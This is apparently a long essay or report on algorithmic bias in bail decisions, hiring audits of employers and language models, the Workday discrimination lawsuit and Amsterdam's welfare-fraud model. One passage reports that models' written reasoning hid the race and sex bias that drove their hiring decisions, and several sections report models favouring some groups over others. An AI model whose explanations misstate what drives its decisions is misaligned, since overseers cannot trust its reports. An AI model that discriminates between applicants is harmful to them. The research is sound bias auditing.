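Repeat arrests are hard to analyse even in a randomised trial. A person enters the Dane County data again only after another arrest, which may depend on the judge's earlier decision, and the score may have influenced that decision. Earlier analyses avoided this problem by using only first arrests. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) develops a way to include later arrests, which matters because a risk score affects people with repeated arrests most often.

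Judges may also change how they use a score as they get used to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County decisions to simulate several judges with different biases in how they respond to the score, and test how much the measured effect would shift. If a judge comes to trust a score only after seeing it every day, a trial that supplies it in half her cases will understate the effect of supplying it in all of them. If she learns to ignore it, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done, a short trial will overstate that effect.

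*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer trial in Utah, in which researchers obtained the materials the judges saw. Utah judges make the first decision about release from an online file, without meeting the defendant. They read the charges, the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, whatever criminal history they choose to look up and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA. They cannot react to a defendant's nervous manner or to parents in the courtroom, so if a judge overrides the score, a researcher can look for the reason in the same pages.

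## Hiring: the same résumé test for employers and language models

Unlike bail, hiring allows paired audits, and researchers can show the same invented applicants to an employer and to a language model. This makes evidence about people and machines easier to compare in hiring than in most other decisions.

Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand published their résumé study in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and employers called back about 9.7 percent of applicants with distinctively white names, compared with 6.5 percent of equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names.

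In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger audit to identify the companies responsible for such gaps. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each company received up to 1,000 applications, spread over 125 counties, so that the quirks of individual managers would average out. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent.

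Discrimination was concentrated, with the worst fifth of companies accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about only one of them. A regulator could start its investigations with those companies.

Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so on average the two had equal chances of a callback. Screening software probably did not cause the differences between companies, since the gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how a company organises recruitment affects how much it discriminates.

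Employers have been slow to change. Quillian and colleagues combined 24 US field experiments from 1989 to 2015 and found that white applicants got 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, a gap that did not change over time. Lippens and colleagues pooled 169 experiments run in several countries between 2005 and 2020. Black applicants got 32 percent fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants got 41 percent fewer than applicants without disabilities, and women got 4 percent more than men. The smaller racial gap that Kline and colleagues found is weak evidence of progress, because they studied only very large employers.

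### Fourteen models, one of them from 2023

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this experiment with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from a similar range of firms and made four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, and 13 of them also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex.

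In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so the gap comes from the pairs where the answers differed. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The table gives the results for half of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female candidates.

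| Model | Release | Candidates accepted | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
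| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, had race gaps that could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was more biased than human employers, citing an adjusted gap of 1.6 percentage points from the study by Kline and colleagues. That study's headline figure is 2.1 points, which is almost the same as the model's gap. The gaps are also hard to compare because GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of candidates, while employers contacted 24 percent. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10 percent of Black-named candidates and 8 percent of white-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

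The claim that models reversed direction after 2023 is based on GPT-3.5 alone, because Gao and colleagues tested no other model from that year. Veldanda and colleagues tested a few models in 2023 and found no detectable bias by race or sex. The results since 2024 are much firmer because they cover models from eight developers.

A model with a gap near zero can also treat many applicants arbitrarily. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, had a race gap of only 0.16 points, but its answer changed with the name in 12 percent of pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these candidates were presumably borderline, and any small change in the text would have changed the answer. Still, an applicant can lose an interview over a name even when the average shows no bias, as women could at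 some of the companies in the employer study.

### What post-training changed

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models in 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The résumés stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status instead of hinting at them through a name. The table compares the 20 post-trained models of the 29 with the human figures from Lippens and colleagues.

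| Compared groups | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates against white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates against non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Women against men | 4% more | 13% more |

The effects in the models are smaller than they may sound. An advantage of 9 percent means that a model choosing between equally qualified Black and white candidates picks the Black candidate about 52 times in 100. The two columns also measure different things, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, whereas the models had to choose one. Few real résumés state the applicant's race, and stating it may make the exercise look like a test of discrimination. Still, recent chat models tend to favour Black and female candidates slightly under two quite different study designs.

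To find out where this came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with versions trained only on raw text. The raw-text versions already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates and against disabled candidates. After post-training, the advantage for Black candidates was about five times as large and the penalty for disability two and a half times as large. Both versions of each model share the same design and early training, so this is good evidence that post-training caused the change.

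This is only partly an amplification of bias, because post-training made nearly everything on the résumé matter more. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and barely responded to qualifications. Post-training multiplied the weight they gave to education, experience, grades and skills by three to five. The researchers' coefficients imply that being Black helped a candidate as much as about 0.9 extra years of education before post-training and 1.0 years after it. Being disabled hurt a candidate as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education before and 0.9 fewer after. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to education, but disabled candidates still lost out more often than before, which is what matters to an applicant.

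Training data may explain why the result for disability was the opposite of those for race and sex. Wang and colleagues examined the roughly 110,000 safety-related examples in the post-training data of the Olmo 3 models, the only models in their study with fully open training data. Material advocating equal standing for disabled people was 34 percent less common than the equivalent for gender and 40 percent less common than for race. This fits the results, but proving that it caused the penalty would require retraining the model with more such material and checking whether the penalty disappeared.

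Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white names found in their training text, and that later post-training reversed it. Wang and colleagues found no preference for white candidates in the raw versions they tested, which doesn't support the first half of that explanation. However, those models are newer and were given the candidates' race explicitly. GPT-3.5 had itself been through post-training, so what the post-training contains probably matters more than whether a model has had any.

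### A study with the opposite result

A widely reported University of Washington study seems to contradict all this. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models favored white and male names. The researchers gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans, and varied the first name. They used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and three models, according to Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 comparisons, one for each model in each of nine occupations.

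Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models rather than chat models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They ranked résumés by their similarity to a job description, much as a search engine ranks pages. Developers build these models to match texts, so they may never have had the kind of post-training that shifted chat models. A score of 27 out of 27 also shows how consistent the preference was, not how large. The two findings can therefore both be true, and the newer audits of chat models offer little reassurance to an employer whose software searches résumés with an embedding model.

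Wilson and Caliskan also found a pattern that separate tests of race and sex would miss. The University of Washington (2024) reported that the models preferred Black women's names 67 percent of the time and Black men's names only 15 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues looked for combined effects of race and sex in their models and found no significant ones.

Different ways of testing the same chat model can also give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran ran a replication across hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name and an analysis they had committed to in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether they asked for a rating or a ranking affected the results about as much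 as the group the name suggested. The same paper cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. Post-training may have changed how models respond to obvious signals such as names, but not to less obvious ones such as dialect.

### Instructions that failed

An employer's simplest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In earlier researchers' simple tests, these instructions brought the gaps between groups close to zero.

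Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With the same instructions against bias, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, a model anyone can download, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

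The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed an obvious possible cause by deleting every phrase in the company descriptions such as Meta's praise for "people from all backgrounds". Nobody has explained why the extra details had this effect, so an employer can't tell in advance which change of wording will bring a gap back.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In one test, doing so removed the gap, but the gap returned once the researchers added the instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, first by keyword and then with another model, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the signal of race or sex changed, and the reasoning mentioned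 neither.

Hiring managers may be no better than language models at explaining their decisions. But researchers could repeat Collier's test from St George's on a model, and the decisions that flipped revealed a bias that was missing from its explanations.

### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to change the model itself. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer to the next. Researchers have found that a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Shifting the activations along that direction makes the model process the text as if it were more typical of one group or the other.

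The repair has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about white and Black candidates, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups. Divide each number by how much it usually varies, then scale the result to a length of one. Call this direction u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
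4. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, move each activation along u until it reaches b.

If v is an activation, and v·u is its position along the direction, the last step is

new v = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose an activation had just two numbers, with an average of (6, 3) for white candidates and (2, 3) for Black candidates. The averages differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 4. The edit changes an activation of either (5, 7) or (1, 7) to (4, 7). It leaves the second number, which might reflect experience, unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, at every layer and for every word or piece of a word.

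They calculated the directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real information technology résumés. The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. Deleting names from résumés can leave other clues to race, such as membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly white university. The repair also worked on résumés without names where that membership was the only clue.

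The repair reduced some models' general ability more than others'. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5. The newer Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. An earlier version of the repair, which removed the direction entirely instead of setting it to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is the most direct correction of a bias in any of the cases so far, and nothing similar is possible with a recruiter. But MMLU doesn't test whether the edited model chooses better or worse employees. Johnson's warning about proxies also applies, because the direction for race may carry information relevant to the job. The tests left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include, and Karvonen and Marks did not try the edit on age or disability. The edit also requires access to a model's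 internal workings. They applied it to four open models, but only the developers could do the same for GPT-4o or Claude.

### Tests on real applicants

Audits with fictitious candidates can reveal unequal treatment, but they can't show who would have been good at the job. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) came closer by using real applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. The applicants recorded answers to five standard questions. Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria.

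| | All assessed applicants | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI gave women and underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher scores than the recruiters did. Avery and colleagues emphasise that the AI's shortlists were more diverse, but the recruiters' were closer to the make-up of the applicants. Whether the AI or the recruiters were biased depends on how good the candidates were.

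A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had found a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having found one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' added almost nothing. This is some evidence that the AI judged applicants better, but the difference between the two was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the AI score explained just 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a new job also depends on other employers' opinions, including any prejudices they have, and doesn't measure how well someone does the work.

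The AI tool could have copied human bias, as the St George's program did, because it had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts. One possible reason it didn't match the recruiters is that it read only transcripts, whereas they watched or listened to the recordings and could usually tell an applicant's sex and often guess their race. No recruiters worked from transcripts alone, so this explanation is untested. If the difference came from what the recruiters saw and heard, an employer could remove it without AI by having people read the answers.

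The recorded interviews also put some applicants off. When the researchers asked applicants only whether they were still interested, 85 percent said yes. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 percent took part, while only 40 percent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would score them made little further difference. A tool that rates women more highly can't help those who have already dropped out, and an audit of its scores would not include them.

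In another large experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose fairly. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to get an offer and 17 percent more likely to be in the job after 30 days. They were also half as likely to report discrimination by sex, though this survey result measures how applicants felt they had been treated, not whether men and women got offers at different rates.

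AI can produce a less gender-balanced list than human recruiters do. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and divided women's chance of selection by men's. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored them, and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at them and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the software for, so the vacancies may have differed. The comparison also counted everyone in the database, qualified or not. Kaya and Bogers think the software may have learned from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex had since hidden these from its recruiters but did not retrain the software during the 27 months of the study.

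### A correction that overshot

Audits of American employers found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants in 25 years. The racial gap reversed direction between OpenAI's models of May 2023 and July 2024. This contrast depends heavily on one old model, but it still supports Mullainathan's view that a machine's decision rule is easier to change than a person's.

It is less clear that anyone corrected the models. In most of them the gap went past zero, by amounts that vary between models, while the penalty for disability grew. If a developer had measured the hiring gap and set out to close it, it should have ended up near zero. The pattern looks more like a side effect of teaching models general norms about race and sex. GPT-5.4-mini came out close to zero on both, so a developer can achieve that result, but it is unclear whether OpenAI was aiming for it or whether it would hold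 with a more realistic prompt.

A small advantage for Black applicants is flawed as compensation for the discrimination they face elsewhere, though some people may consider it fair. It doesn't go to the people whom earlier employers or models turned away, and it depends on which model a company happens to use. Preferring applicants because of their race is also disparate treatment, whichever race benefits. People could at least debate a deliberate policy, but an employer using such a model probably doesn't know that it is giving anyone an advantage.

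Testing a model takes little effort compared with sending tens of thousands of applications to employers. But the result holds only for the model version, instructions and way of signalling race that were tested. An employer would have to repeat the test on its own set-up whenever any of these changed.

Human discrimination is easier to regulate in one respect, because much of it comes from a minority of companies that an audit can identify. Wang and colleagues found the biases they measured in models from every developer they tested. Changing the software employers use could therefore spread the same small bias to companies that had not discriminated before.

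## The Workday lawsuit: one screening system used by many employers

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, many of them to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

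These allegations are unproven, and no court has ruled on whether the tools discriminate. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its AI tools "don't make hiring decisions", and that its customers stay in full control of hiring.

### Whether a software vendor can be liable

US employment discrimination law mainly regulates employers, so Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, dismissed Mobley's complaint in 2022 but supported this argument in court in 2024. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the EEOC argued that a vendor can become an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs.

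Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), her test was whether employers had delegated functions they would traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

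In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group suit that people must opt into. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software only applied criteria that an employer had chosen. Mobley alleges that the software also makes its own recommendations.

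One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Such a tool could disadvantage older people without using their age, for example if they describe the same skills in older terms. The plaintiffs have to prove that Candidate Skills Match does disadvantage them.

Workday objected that employers can switch these features off or ignore them. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is the same question for everyone in the group, however much weight each employer gives the system's results. But the standard at that stage was low, with the court relying mostly on plausible allegations, and certification's only immediate effect was a notice inviting applicants to join.

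Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. In June she refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under this law for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, the law can protect applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software inferred ill health from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's new race discrimination claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

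### Workday's attempt to break up the group

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Judge Lin to split it into individual cases. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, and Lin will hear them on 9 March 2027.

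Only people whom Workday's AI scored belong in the group, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. Workday could help settle the point, because it confirmed in 2025 that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's score.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation year as a proxy for age, much as British researchers had used surnames as a proxy for race.

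Third, Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose employers reject 95 percent of applications without such a feature and 97 percent with one. An applicant's results would look much the same in both cases, even though the feature had cut the chance of success from 5 to 3 percent.

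Mobley's own record is weak evidence for the same reason. If each application had a 3 percent chance of success, about one in 20 people who applied for 100 jobs would fail every time by chance. A court needs to compare the scores of similar older and younger applicants, and neither side has published such a comparison.

### Ten employers with one system

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one system that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 30 percent, or 300,000 in a million. In both cases, a qualified applicant to all ten jobs receives three wrongful rejections on average.

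This can happen even when the systems differ. Suppose each employer has its own system, but they all tend to underrate the same third of applicants, rejecting them 60 percent of the time and everyone else 15 percent. The average rejection rate is still 30 percent, but now about 2,000 applicants in a million are rejected by every employer.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it in 2021 and found that it can hurt employers too. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their finding that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a separate, less accurate method. When two firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the next name on the list. If it had its own ranking, its first choice would often still be available.

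In another model from the same summary, monoculture can make applicants better off on average, because those whom the shared algorithm rates highly get several offers and can pick the job they prefer. Applicants whom the algorithm rejects don't get this benefit.

According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that shutting people out on this scale is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who kept getting rejected and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected signs of his mental health condition and marked him down for them.

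The same paper questions how much a more varied system would help. If the number of jobs stays the same, considering more candidates makes little difference unless it changes who gets hired, and then someone else goes without a job. This is a good objection for a single round of hiring, but over several years it matters whether the same people lose each time, because a long spell of unemployment can damage someone's health, finances and later chances of finding work.

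### Evidence from four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this using records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games. Mobley's complaint mentions pymetrics, but Workday says it only connects employers to such outside tools, so the study is not evidence about Workday's own software.

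The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It then recommends applicants who play like the staff. On average, it turned down 41.8 percent of applicants.

Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent got no recommendation. If every job had turned down the average share and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Bommasani and colleagues also allowed for differences between jobs and still found more people rejected for every job they applied for than chance would predict. Of those who applied for ten jobs, pymetrics rejected 4 percent every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

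Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. But pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, and its models apparently reward similar styles of play. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Still, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 jobs to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

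Human recruiters at different firms can also make the same mistakes. They may all distrust a career gap or prefer graduates of the same universities. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that every employer can reject the same person even when they share no algorithm.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this overlap in the 83,000 fictitious applications from the audit of large US employers. They treated applications with the same name and other personal details as if one person had sent them, and found that rejections overlapped about as much as they would if employers had decided independently. They take this as a sign that the extra overlap at pymetrics comes from its centralised system.

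That comparison is weak evidence that human employers' decisions are uncorrelated. The audit used invented applicants who were about equally attractive to employers, which removed most of the differences they might agree on. The applicants to pymetrics were real people, and some of those it rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. The study is still good evidence that one vendor's decisions are correlated.

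### Recruiters who follow the software

In its defence, Workday points out that its customers decide whom to hire. This arrangement is common. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether such a review removes bias by asking 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interviews. Each scenario had four equally qualified men, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and a fifth man who was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they took both white candidates,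 estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

| Simulated AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People followed the recommendations whichever group the bias favored. The advice could sway even those who rated it as poor. Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to make people about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

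Participants without advice treated the groups about equally, so the experiment shows that a reviewer can pass on a system's bias without having any noticeable bias of their own. It doesn't show that people would accept a worse candidate on a computer's advice, because the four main candidates were equally good and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants were also not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake.

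The Jobindex study by Kaya and Bogers suggests that professional recruiters may do better when they have time. But the jobs in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications. A recruiter who reads only the recommended ones can't correct a wrongful rejection, because they never see the rejected application.

A final human decision is therefore a weak defence unless the employer can show that its recruiters look at rejected candidates and sometimes choose them. It isn't a complete legal defence either, because Lin held that Mobley's claim covers software that takes part in a decision, even if it can't reject anyone automatically. An employer could measure a particular tool's influence by hiding its scores from recruiters for a random half of vacancies and comparing whom they choose with and without the scores.

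### Who can order a correction

Mobley's federal claims now depend on disparate impact, which the US government has become less willing to enforce. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give these cases low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC guidance on hiring software, which the agency had cited in support of Mobley, was later deleted. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they have to pay for the investigation themselves, without a regulator's powers to demand records.

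New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that the state comptroller criticised the law's enforcement in December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, which makes it easy to avoid. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

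An audit can miss discrimination if it combines results from different jobs. US regulators often use the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate may justify an investigation. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. The tool fails the test for each job, but if each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rate is 50 percent for both groups.

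Something similar happened at pymetrics, although the company tries to remove bias from each model. Overall, it recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about 11 percent of them showed a large and statistically significant disadvantage for Black applicants. Those jobs received a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. New York's official guidance appears to let auditors merge data across jobs and even employers, which would hide disparities in individual jobs.

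Some state laws are stricter. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. The law gives employers a reason to check the screening systems they buy, but it doesn't directly require vendors to change those systems. California's law may be more useful against vendors, because under Lin's June ruling Workday could be liable for its own conduct.

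### One vendor or many employers

A suit against a vendor can reveal biases too small to detect at any one employer, because it can pool data from many of them. Suppose a tool recommends 50 percent of younger applicants and 45 percent of equally qualified older ones. At an employer with 200 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, as large as the gap itself, so the result could easily be chance. Across 100 such employers, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation.

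If the plaintiffs won, a court could order Workday to change its software for every customer, while a successful case against one employer would leave other employers using the same tool.

But all this depends on the tool working much the same way for every employer. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer configures them. If the bias comes mainly from particular employers, it makes more sense to sue those employers. The audit of large US companies found racial discrimination concentrated in a minority of them, and changing a vendor's software would not stop recruiters at those companies from discriminating.

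The Workday case has moved slowly. Mobley first complained to the EEOC in June 2021. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) considered the plaintiffs' request for six more months. The plaintiffs said Workday had produced documents late or incompletely, forcing them to postpone "virtually all depositions". By the hearing in March 2027, nearly six years will have passed since the first complaint, without a ruling on whether the software is biased.

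Compensation would take longer still. Lin has suggested that a trial could first decide whether Workday is liable and must change its tools, and then consider damages person by person. Applicants can ask for changes to the tools without proving they would have got a job, but their qualifications could affect whether they are entitled to money. If Lin breaks up the group, each of the 15,000 applicants would have to sue separately and use records held by Workday and its customers to show that Workday's AI had scored their application.

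## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an attempt to build a fair system

Mobley's lawyers are still trying to get the records that would show how Workday's tools treated applicants. Amsterdam's city government, by contrast, tested its Smart Check software for bias before using it, tried to remove the bias it found, and let journalists check the results. The software picked out welfare applications for investigation. In its one live trial, it again appeared biased, but against different people.

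Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project together. The main article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures.

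### Why the city wanted an algorithm

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

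In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. Staff projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because residents who are overpaid benefits may have to repay the excess.

The city also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed help with childcare costs. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Software was only part of the failure. *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, by the Dutch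 research organisation TNO, attributes the false accusations to blind adherence to the tax authority's strict rules.

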